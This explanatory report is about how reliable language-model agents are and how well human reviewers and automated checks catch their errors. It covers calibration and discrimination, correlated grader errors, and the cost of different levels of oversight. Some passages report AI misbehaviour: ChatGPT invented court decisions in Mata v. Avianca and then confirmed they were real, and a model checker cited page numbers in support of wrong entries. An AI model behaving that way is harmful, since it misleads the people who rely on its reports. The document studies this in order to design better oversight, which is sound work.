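GAIA has three difficulty levels. Level 1 questions need one or two steps, level 2 questions need three to five, and level 3 questions need six or more. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 72% of questions correctly at level 1, 67% at level 2 and 42% at level 3, in results from before the team closed the leaks. The newer study also found that accuracy fell at higher levels, and the gap between strong and weak models was widest at level 3.

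Consistency, by contrast, fell for some models and rose for others as tasks got harder. This happens because the formula gives the lowest scores to tasks that a model solves about half the time. If a strong model's chance of success falls from 90% on easy tasks to 50% on hard ones, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. If a weak model's chance falls from 50% to 10%, its consistency rises from 0 to 0.64, but only because it now fails nearly every time.

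Resource use became less predictable on hard tasks for most models. Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on them, so a budget based on easy tasks would be too low. Calibration and discrimination got slightly worse, with large differences between models. Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats about equally well at every difficulty level, so a company could test for these on easier tasks and get a fair guide to harder ones. Sensitivity to rewording varied more across levels, so the company would need to test that on hard tasks too.

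### Confidence that is accurate on average but useless for checking

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated at 80% if 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Discrimination is whether the model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The Princeton study measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

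Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. A reviewer has time to check 20 answers from each model, starting with those that have the lowest confidence.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 100 | 95% on 80, 20% on 20 | 99% on 80, 90% on 20 |
| Errors in the high-confidence group | – | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Errors in the low-confidence group | – | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
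| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Errors the reviewer finds | 4 on average | 16 | 16 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated, but it states the same confidence for every answer, so the reviewer can only pick 20 at random to check, which leaves 16 errors among the other 80. With model D, the reviewer checks the 20 answers with the lowest stated confidence and misses four errors. Model E's stated confidence is far too high, but it ranks the answers exactly as well as model D's, so the reviewer finds just as many errors.

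Someone with a fixed amount of time for checking answers therefore needs good discrimination. Calibration matters for rules that use the stated confidence itself, such as the threshold that Kalai and colleagues derive from the penalty for a wrong answer. A manager who accepted every answer with at least 85% confidence would accept all 20 of model E's errors.

Between Google's small models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA improved from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model makes far fewer mistakes, but its confidence is little help in finding them. Rabanser and colleagues report that, across the study, calibration improved noticeably in recent models but discrimination on GAIA stagnated or got worse.

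The score doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The difference matters because overconfidence lets wrong answers through, while underconfidence wastes a reviewer's time on correct ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

The study's overall predictability score can hide poor discrimination. It is 1 minus the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 0.80 on GAIA, although their discrimination scores were 0.76 and 0.57. Flash would have scored about 0.84 by stating 79% confidence in every answer, though that would not have helped a reviewer choose which answers to check. GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.77 by always stating its own average, so its individual ratings added some information.

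On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, setting aside low-confidence answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random. They name Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. GPT-5.5 is probably another, since Princeton's averages imply a discrimination score of about 0.72 for it. These scores rest on very little evidence, because a model that passes 80% of 26 tasks leaves only about five tasks' worth of failures to detect.

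### Agreement between samples and other signals

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so a user who repeated the question would have seen that it was guessing. A method called semantic entropy, published in 2024, refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" don't count as disagreement.

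Comparing a model's repeated answers can reveal mistakes that vary from run to run, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. If model B's wrong answers to a given task are always the same, taking the majority of its five answers would raise its accuracy from 80% to 94%. When all five agree, which happens on about a third of tasks, the answer is almost certain to be right. Model A's five answers agree on every task, but they are wrong on a fifth of tasks.

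Models often repeat their mistakes. In Tank and Nama's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer about customs duties three times. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 would have failed a second run on about two-thirds of the tasks it failed the first time. Some of those second runs would have given a different wrong answer. Comparing the answers would reveal these cases, but the study's consistency score doesn't, because it records only whether each run passed.

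Five runs also cost about five times as much as one. If an agent issues refunds or sends email, repeated runs would require a copy of the system in which its actions have no real effect. Checking whether runs agree is therefore more practical for questions with short answers than for long jobs.

Rabanser and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves because they consider this the only method available to ordinary users of frontier models. They point out that companies don't give users access to the models' internal calculations, that training a separate program to predict failures requires labelled examples for each model, and that using a second model as a judge adds delay and cost. Their claim is too strong for simple questions, because anyone can ask a question twice and compare the answers.

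Developers can also train the model to state its chance of being right, as in the behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning described earlier. Its reward includes the same squared gap as the Brier score, so it favours model D over model C, although both are perfectly calibrated. If this training works outside the training setting, it could improve discrimination as well as calibration.

### Objections to the study

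Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They chose GAIA and τ-bench because the first is open-ended and the second is tightly structured, and the results differ between them. Neither requires agents to produce a long report or a workbook, so the scores may not carry over to that kind of office work.

They also used only one harness for each benchmark. They say another harness could give different results, and they plan to test Claude Code and Codex. This is a serious limitation, given how much the harness mattered on MBABench and OfficeEval. A harness that checks the model's work could make results more consistent without any change to the model.

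The overall reliability score weights consistency, predictability and robustness equally. Rabanser and colleagues call this a subjective choice and invite users to change the weights or drop a measure, since a brainstorming tool, for instance, should give different ideas each time. They leave safety out of the average because a model that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a high score.

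The way the reliability score is built also affects the study's main conclusion, that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Most models already score above 0.85 on robustness, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removes. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the share of failed τ-bench tasks fell by 53%, and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by 50%. On GAIA, the reductions were 61% and 38%. By this measure, reliability improved less than accuracy on GAIA but almost as much on τ-bench. Other models did worse, and Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

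Rabanser and colleagues answer a more basic objection, that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but say current models are far from that on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

The pass^k formula shows that the objection holds only for models that are close to perfect. At an average of 80%, pass^5 can range from 33%, if the model resembles B, to 80%, if it resembles A. At an average of 99%, pass^5 must be between 95% and 99%, so the average alone is nearly enough. None of the 15 models in the study averaged more than 80% over the two benchmarks, but the newest of them dates from May 2026, and more capable models have come out since.

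## How well people and automatic checks catch model errors

The error rates in the sections above describe a model's work before anyone has reviewed it. How many errors reach a client or a database also depends on the catch rate, d, which is the share of errors that a check detects. If a share q of the outputs contain an error, and somebody fixes every error the check finds, then

share of outputs still wrong = q × (1 − d)

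Suppose a model gets 20% of its summaries wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the bad ones. That leaves 8% of all summaries wrong. If a better model gets 10% wrong, but the reviewer checks less carefully and catches only 20% of the bad ones, 8% are still wrong.

A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, so the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that a check flags, matters too. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a check that catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of sound outputs raises 120 justified flags and 80 false ones. If only 10 are wrong, it raises 6 justified flags and 99 false ones, and the people handling the flags will soon stop taking them seriously.

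### Why reviewers miss errors

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, a reviewer who spends V minutes looking has a catch rate of

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

When κ is 5 minutes, checking for five minutes catches 63% of errors, and checking for ten catches 86%. If errors take four times as long to find (κ = 20 minutes), checking for five minutes catches only 22%. Long outputs and plausible-looking mistakes both lower the catch rate because they make errors take longer to find.

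The formula assumes that reviewers will recognise an error when they reach it. Someone who doesn't know that a contract needs a termination clause won't notice that one is missing, however long they look.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, known from studies of visual search, in which people who seldom see a positive case tend to answer "negative" more often and so miss more of the real positives. Adding a second or third reviewer helps less than expected, because all of them see the same low rate of errors and shift toward answering "negative".

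Misplaced trust can have a similar effect. Lijo had a language model check short briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafts' error rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when they gave the true rate. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none under the true rate. The experiment was small and used a single AI reviewer with explicit costs, so it isn't direct evidence about people, but it does show that a reviewer can perform much worse by checking less, without losing any ability.

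Over-trust may explain a result from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 experiment with management consultants. The researchers deliberately chose one task that looked ordinary but that the model handled badly. According to Lijo, consultants with the model finished that task faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. Lijo cautions that over-trust isn't the only possible explanation, since people with little at stake might not check much anyway.

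### Experiments on people reviewing AI answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether explanations and sources help people spot wrong answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions after seeing a model's answer, which was sometimes wrong. Each model answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The rejection rates below follow from the published accuracy figures.

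| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Minutes spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people more willing to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised the share of errors people caught by only ten percentage points and added half a minute per question. Participants who had sources opened one only about a quarter of the time.

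These catch rates are probably lower than they would be for everyday questions. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so participants' hunches tended to mislead them. This is why people who saw only an answer rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The participants were also paid volunteers with no stake in the result.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants did better on those questions than on the ones with consistent explanations. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. An explanation helps reviewers if it contains something they can check, and most of the fluent ones didn't.

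Professionals may be much better than non-experts at catching model errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the studies it covers found automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, and four didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field.

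Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce experts' accuracy even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

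When the advice was bad, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, not produced by a language model, and they were wrong 30% of the time, which no hospital would knowingly accept in a product. Errors that frequent should have been easier to catch than rare ones.

Seeing a model's reasoning doesn't seem to reliably help experts catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's chain of thought didn't restore it.

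Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, report a more encouraging result. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten aspects, from accuracy to pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by moving some of the AI's scores at least two points on the five-point scale, and 26 of these errors were usable.

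Experts rated how much they agreed with AI scores, some of which had been altered to include errors. Their ratings separated the planted errors from sound scores with a discrimination of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Seeing the unaltered AI scores also brought the experts' own scores closer to the reference answers, but this may overstate the improvement because the researchers had used the AI's comments in settling those answers.

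The conditions for reviewers were close to ideal. The experts had been warned that the assistant could be wrong, every planted error was visible in the video, and they had already scored the videos themselves. Scoring first probably matters most, because it gives reviewers an independent answer to compare with the model's. But it also means doing the work twice, so in an office it's practical only for a sample of tasks or a few key figures.

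### When output grows faster than review

Reviewers in experiments handle a fixed number of items, but at work a model that speeds up production also gives reviewers more to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this at a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double output per engineer with AI. Their data, from January 2024 to April 2026, cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, each a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it joins the product.

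Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company handled the extra load mainly with automation.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had time for only a certain number of careful reviews and approved the extra work without checking it carefully. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, though, because a reviewer can read work carefully and approve it without commenting.

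The obvious signs of trouble didn't appear, although one would expect more bad code to get through. The company accepted 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, a change He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

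He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It is much weaker evidence about the catch rate. The human comments may never have caught many serious defects, or the AI reviewers may now catch the same ones. The model's code may also have improved enough to offset weaker review. A change gets undone only after somebody notices the fault, so undiscovered defects aren't counted. The acceptance rate is even weaker evidence, because a lenient reviewer accepts more.

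It is unclear whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether they used AI.

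### A review that checked the wrong thing

The court case *Mata v. Avianca* shows that a document can pass several checks and still contain obvious inventions. In 2023 a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and his brief cited court decisions that didn't exist. According to the judge's June 2023 ruling, a colleague signed the brief after reading it for flow and grammar, without looking up the cases. When the lawyer later asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it said yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the court. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

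Reading for style catches almost no invented citations, because they are written like real ones. Asking the same model to confirm the cases worked little better, since whatever led it to invent a case could also lead it to confirm it. Looking up each case in a legal database would have caught all the invented ones in minutes, and should have been done before the colleague signed.

The more common error in HalluHard is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. To catch this in a legal citation, somebody has to read the decision, because looking up the case would only show that it exists.

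### Exact tests, source comparison and model graders

An exact test is a small program that checks a definite property, such as whether a ledger balances or a cited case appears in a database. It takes almost no effort to repeat and catches every error of the kind it covers, but someone has to think of that kind of error beforehand. A test that compares only the final figure will pass a workbook with a faulty formula that happens to give the right answer, as in one of the MBABench tasks.

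Source comparison checks each statement in the output against the source documents, as Vectara's classifier does for summaries. It misses omissions because it only checks statements that appear in the output. To find omissions, the checker has to read the source and decide what the output should have included.

A second language model can judge things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether an analysis answers the question. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared a model grader with fixed rules on 60 test cases. The two agreed on 63% of the cases, barely more than expected by chance. The paper attributes this to the rules checking the structure of the output while the grader judges its content. Low agreement for that reason supports using both.

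#### What model checkers find, and what they miss

The simplest way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors and count how many the checker finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the errors. Together they caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

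Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would matter a lot to anyone pooling the results of several systems. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both detection and false alarms for one AI checker of research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, including 67% of those in formulas and 54% of those in cross-references. Human researchers also checked 316 problems it had flagged in published papers and confirmed 83% of them. An author would therefore find most of its flags worth reading, but couldn't treat a clean report as proof that the paper was sound.

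Some checkers do far worse. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers deliberately put errors into a table of facts taken from documents, then asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 cells affected by swapped rows and columns. The reported results add up to 2 of 61 wrong entries caught. The model also cited page numbers to support wrong entries, so a reviewer who saw them would have had good reason to think the check had worked. This was only one model on one small set of documents.

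Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, tested one grader on two sets of incorrect statements. The grader scored 0.94 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.83 on errors physicians curated. The study also found omissions to be a particular weakness.

### How good is MBABench's grader?

Most scores for office deliverables come from model graders, so the share of errors these graders catch affects the benchmarks as well as any checks a company might run. Yen and colleagues validated their Gemini 2.5 Pro grader in two ways.

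They first planted 54 errors in correct workbooks, and the grader caught 50, by a count of their published results. It missed two colour-scheme faults and both errors in absolute references, which keep a formula pointing at the same cell when somebody copies it elsewhere. Missing a colour fault is harmless, but a broken reference can make every row below the first one wrong. Two examples are too few to say how often the grader would miss such errors.

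They then compared the grader's verdicts on real agents' workbooks with 408 expert annotations. The grader's accuracy was 0.92. Its balanced accuracy, which gives passes and fails equal weight, was 0.88, and its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are justified, was 0.85. Together, these figures imply that it got roughly 79% of the rarer verdicts right and 97% of the more common ones.

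The published averages don't show whether "fail" or "pass" was the rarer verdict. If it was "fail", the grader missed about one fault in five, which is much worse than its 0.92 accuracy suggests. If it was "pass", the grader caught nearly every fault but wrongly failed about one sound item in five.

The grader did catch the off-by-one formula and the pasted results described earlier, but it had a reference solution to compare them with. A manager checking a new financial model has no correct version, so the same grader would probably catch fewer errors in an office. Setting it up also took five experts more than 700 hours of work on the rubric, the planted errors and the annotations.

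### Why a second checker adds less than expected

Suppose two checkers each catch 70% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss the same one 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and together they catch 91%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing. For cases in between, write m for each checker's miss rate, 1 − d, and ρ for the correlation between their misses. Then

probability that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

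| Correlation between misses | Errors caught by at least one of the two |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.21 | 87% |
| 0.56 | 79% |
| 1 | 70% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. The average correlation between errors was 0.21 for ten graders built from small open-weight models and 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These last three were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

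Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent graders,

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the actual number. The ten small graders were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three frontier graders were worth 1.4. A majority vote of the three was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. When all three agree that a report is fine, then, it's much weaker evidence than three separate approvals would seem to be.

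A second checker from another company may still make the same errors as the first. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer did share more errors, so the evidence is mixed. Both studies found more overlap among the more accurate models. Perhaps the errors these models still make are on problems that are hard for all of them, but the correlation hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for one measure of difficulty.

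Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.07. But weak graders also make many mistakes of their own. A mixed panel of 11 graders was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier models alone. Changing the type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of model built for such decisions and found that both were wrong in the same places.

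Pooling the errors found by Litvak's systems raised the total from 71 to 93, which shows that several models can still be worth using. Each system could add errors to a common list, whereas a majority vote discards an error that only one grader notices. However, the list also includes every system's false alarms.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a model used as a second reader in medicine improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the clinician. A lawyer skimming a brief and a model checking its wording might both miss an invented case, but a database search would catch it. Before relying on two checks, a team can run both on past work with known errors and count how many errors get past both, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

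## How much oversight a task needs

How much of a language model's output a company should check depends on how often the model fails at that particular task and how much harm an uncaught error would do. Checking everything wastes effort on tasks the model almost never gets wrong. The same model might therefore need no review for one job and full review for another.

### When checking every output pays

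Let e be the error rate on the task, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, c the cost of checking one output, d the catch rate, and r the cost of repairing an error that the check finds. Without a check, errors cost e × L per output on average. With one, the average cost is

c + e × (d × r + (1 − d) × L)

because the company pays for every check, repairs the errors it catches and still suffers the ones it misses. Checking every output is cheaper when

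e > c/(d × (L − r))

This applies only if L is greater than r. Otherwise it is better to leave an error than to repair it, so there is no point in looking for one.

In an invented case, a check costs $2, catches 70% of errors and leads to repairs that cost $10 each. If an uncaught error costs $200, checking saves money when the error rate is above 2/(0.7 × 190), or about 1.5%. If an uncaught error costs $20,000, the threshold drops to about 0.014%, or one error in 7,000 outputs. Checking a model with a 1% error rate would therefore lose money in the first case and save far more than it costs in the second.

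A worse check raises the threshold. If reviewers caught only 20% of errors, the threshold for a $200 loss would be 5.3%, and a model with 3% errors would no longer justify a $2 check. The model's work would be no safer, so the company should look for a better check rather than conclude that the task needs none.

Factories used a simpler version of this rule long before language models existed. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, which is to inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the finished product, and otherwise to inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so the threshold was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so testing them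 all wasted about $0.30 per circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 of them.

In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. Checking every transaction would therefore save money if the error rate was above 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so checking was worthwhile even though only 1 in 1,000 transactions had a mistake.

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every bad part and that a final test stops any product containing one. Neither assumption holds for most office work, because reviewers miss errors and a wrong figure in a report may reach a client without anyone noticing. The version above therefore includes d and L.

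### Choosing the model and the check together

A better model and a better check both let fewer errors through, so it makes sense to choose them together. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.05 per task and makes errors on 5% of tasks, while a frontier model costs $1 and makes errors on 1%. Checking and repair cost the same as before. In each cell below, the first number is the price of the model plus any check, and the second is the average cost of errors, including repairs.

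| Arrangement | L = $5 | L = $200 | L = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, unchecked | 0.05 + 0.25 = **$0.30** | 0.05 + 10.00 = $10.05 | 0.05 + 1,000 = $1,000.05 |
| Cheap, checked | 2.05 + 0.43 = $2.48 | 2.05 + 3.35 = $5.40 | 2.05 + 300.35 = $302.40 |
| Frontier, unchecked | 1.00 + 0.05 = $1.05 | 1.00 + 2.00 = **$3.00** | 1.00 + 200 = $201.00 |
| Frontier, checked | 3.00 + 0.09 = $3.09 | 3.00 + 0.67 = $3.67 | 3.00 + 60.07 = **$63.07** |

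The cheap model without a check costs least when an error costs $5, the frontier model without a check when an error costs $200, and the frontier model with a check when an error costs $20,000. Switching to the frontier model saves money once an error costs more than about $24, which is the difference in price divided by the difference in error rate ($0.95/0.04). Adding a check to the frontier model saves money once an error costs more than about $296.

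Checking the cheap model's work is never the best option here. The frontier model makes a fifth as many errors for an extra $0.95, while a $2 check misses 30% of the cheap model's errors. This result depends on the check being slow and imperfect. Suppose an automatic test cost $0.10 and caught 95% of errors. If each uncaught error cost $200, the cheap model with the test would cost about $1.13 per task, less than any other arrangement. Cheap models are therefore most attractive for work that a program can verify.

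When an error the reviewer misses costs $20,000, missed errors account for $60 of the $63 cost per task. Raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% would save about $40 per task, so a check that achieved this would be worth buying even if it were much more expensive.

*TimeStampEval* (2025) reports a small pilot of a search task in which GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest cost per correct answer, at $0.037, compared with $0.090 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing each model's total cost by its cost per correct answer gives three correct answers for nano and nine for Gemini. The six extra correct answers cost $0.70, so Gemini was the better buy if a failure cost more than about 12 cents. GPT-4.1 cost nearly three times as much as Gemini but also got nine right.

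A more expensive model can be harder to justify for large deliverables. On Harvey's legal benchmark, GPT-6 Astra cost $13.45 more per task than GPT-6 Luna, and its completion rate was 5.3 percentage points higher. If a deliverable is useless unless it is perfect, Astra is worth the extra money only when a failure costs more than about $250. This estimate is rough because chance may explain part of the difference in completion rates.

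### What an error costs

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines L, the price of error, as the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. It also prices waiting for an answer and getting no answer, so that a company can compare models on a single number.

They illustrate the method with medical diagnosis. A malpractice suit costs about $500,000, and two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error. They estimate that a doctor faces one suit per 100,000 diagnoses and makes an error in one diagnosis out of 100. The average cost of an error is then

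$500,000 × (2/3) × (1/100,000)/(1/100) = $333

Elsewhere they round the estimate up to about $1,000. Both figures cover only what a doctor or insurer pays out, but most diagnostic errors never lead to a lawsuit, and the patient bears the harm. L should include losses to everyone affected by the error, because a hospital that used $333 would check too little from the patient's point of view, even if that figure were right for its own accounts.

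Many decisions don't need an exact value for the loss from a mistake. In the example above, the frontier model with a check is the cheapest of the four arrangements for any loss above $296, so a manager who knows that a mistake would cost thousands can choose it without a more precise figure. Zellinger and Thomson similarly recommend comparing models over a range of prices, since one model is often the best choice across much of that range.

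The paper's experiment used difficult questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times more per question than the others but made far fewer errors. Assuming that waiting costs nothing, they were the better choice when an error cost more than $0.01 according to the paper's abstract, or $0.20 according to its detailed results. A mistake that makes someone redo five minutes of work costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

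From this, Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies should typically use the most powerful model available for work that people would otherwise do. That is reasonable for short questions, which cost only cents even with an expensive model. It's less convincing for agents that cost $10 or $20 per task, or for tasks on which the cheaper model is just as accurate.

### Measuring the error rate on one's own tasks

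The company has to measure e by giving the model real tasks and grading the results. Published benchmarks can't supply it, because e depends on the company's own files, instructions and harness. A simple random sample may be misleading if the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 tasks use a single file and have an error rate of 0.5%, while the other 100 need several files and have a rate of 10.5%. The average is 1.5%, which is the threshold for a $200 loss.

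| What people check | Cost of checks and errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,000 |
| Everything | $3,005 |
| Only the tasks with several files | $1,804 |

Checking the right tenth of the work cuts the cost by 40%, even though checking seems to matter little if you look only at the average. The company should therefore sort tasks by what makes them difficult, such as the number of files or steps, then sample and grade each group separately.

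Graders should not know whether a person or a model produced an output, or which model it was. People who expect a frontier model to be right may check its output less carefully. Mixing in work done by employees helps hide the source and shows how often people make mistakes on the same tasks. It's better still if graders work out the key figures themselves before they see the output.

#### No errors in n trials

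If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n.

With 200 clean trials, that upper limit is 1.5%, which is just low enough to stop checking every output when an error costs $200. If an error costs $20,000, the company would need about 21,000 clean trials. Grading them at $2 each would cost $42,000 and would in effect mean checking 21,000 outputs. When errors cost this much, a company will hardly ever have enough evidence to drop review.

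The limit also depends on how many errors the graders catch. If they catch only 70%, the limit becomes 3/(0.7 × n), so 200 apparently clean trials support only an error rate below 2.1%. The company would need about 285 to support a rate below 1.5%. The trials must also be different tasks that resemble future work, since running one task 200 times shows only that the model can do that task.

A model can be good enough and still fail this test. The hypothetical frontier model, with a true error rate of 1%, would complete 200 trials without an error only 13% of the time. One error in 200 raises the upper limit on the estimated error rate to about 2.4%. It would usually take well over 1,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that this model's error rate is below 1.5%.

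Managers don't always need that much confidence. If each error costs $200 and the true error rate is 2%, a company that stops checking loses about $0.66 more per task than if it had continued. A wrong decision costs little when the error rate is close to the threshold, so a few hundred trials may be enough for low-value work.

### Levels of oversight

Between checking nothing and checking everything there are several other options, and a company may also decide not to use a model at all.

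| Level | What people do | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Fix errors if they happen to notice them | Labels on internal email, first drafts that the user will rewrite |
| Sampling | Grade a random share of outputs | Routine work with a measured error rate below the threshold |
| Selective review | Check the hard or doubtful outputs before use | Work in which errors cluster in identifiable tasks |
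| Full review | Check every output before use | Work with an error rate above the threshold |
| Approval of actions | Approve an agent's step before it takes effect | Payments, deletions and email to outsiders |
| No delegation | Do the task themselves | Work that costs as much to check as to do, or that people should decide |

The last level, where a person does the task, can be the cheapest when errors are expensive. Suppose the person takes an hour, at a cost of $40, and makes an error 0.1% of the time. If an uncaught error costs $20,000, the person's work costs $60 on average, including losses from errors, compared with $63 for the frontier model with a check. If an uncaught error costs $200, the person's work costs about $40, compared with $3 for the unchecked frontier model.

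Sampling shows how often errors happen, but it doesn't stop many of them. If people check one output in ten and catch 70% of the errors in those outputs, 93% of all errors still get through. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) notes that Deming objected to a related practice, accepting or rejecting a whole batch after testing a sample, because it guaranteed that some customers would get defective products. But he didn't want factories to stop inspecting altogether. According to SPC for Excel, even "no inspection" requires a company to inspect enough to know that its supplier's defect rate is stable.

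Course notes from the University of Rhode Island similarly reserve skipping inspection for suppliers with a stable process that has already met quality requirements. A language model has no such record when it starts on a company's work, so it would make sense to review all of its outputs at first, then move to sampling when enough graded outputs support the change.

The level of oversight can also go back up. SQC Online describes an industrial standard that switches between normal, tightened and reduced inspection depending on the quality of recent batches. The standard also has a rule for discontinuing inspection under certain conditions. A team using a model could similarly agree in advance how many errors in a sample will bring back full review.

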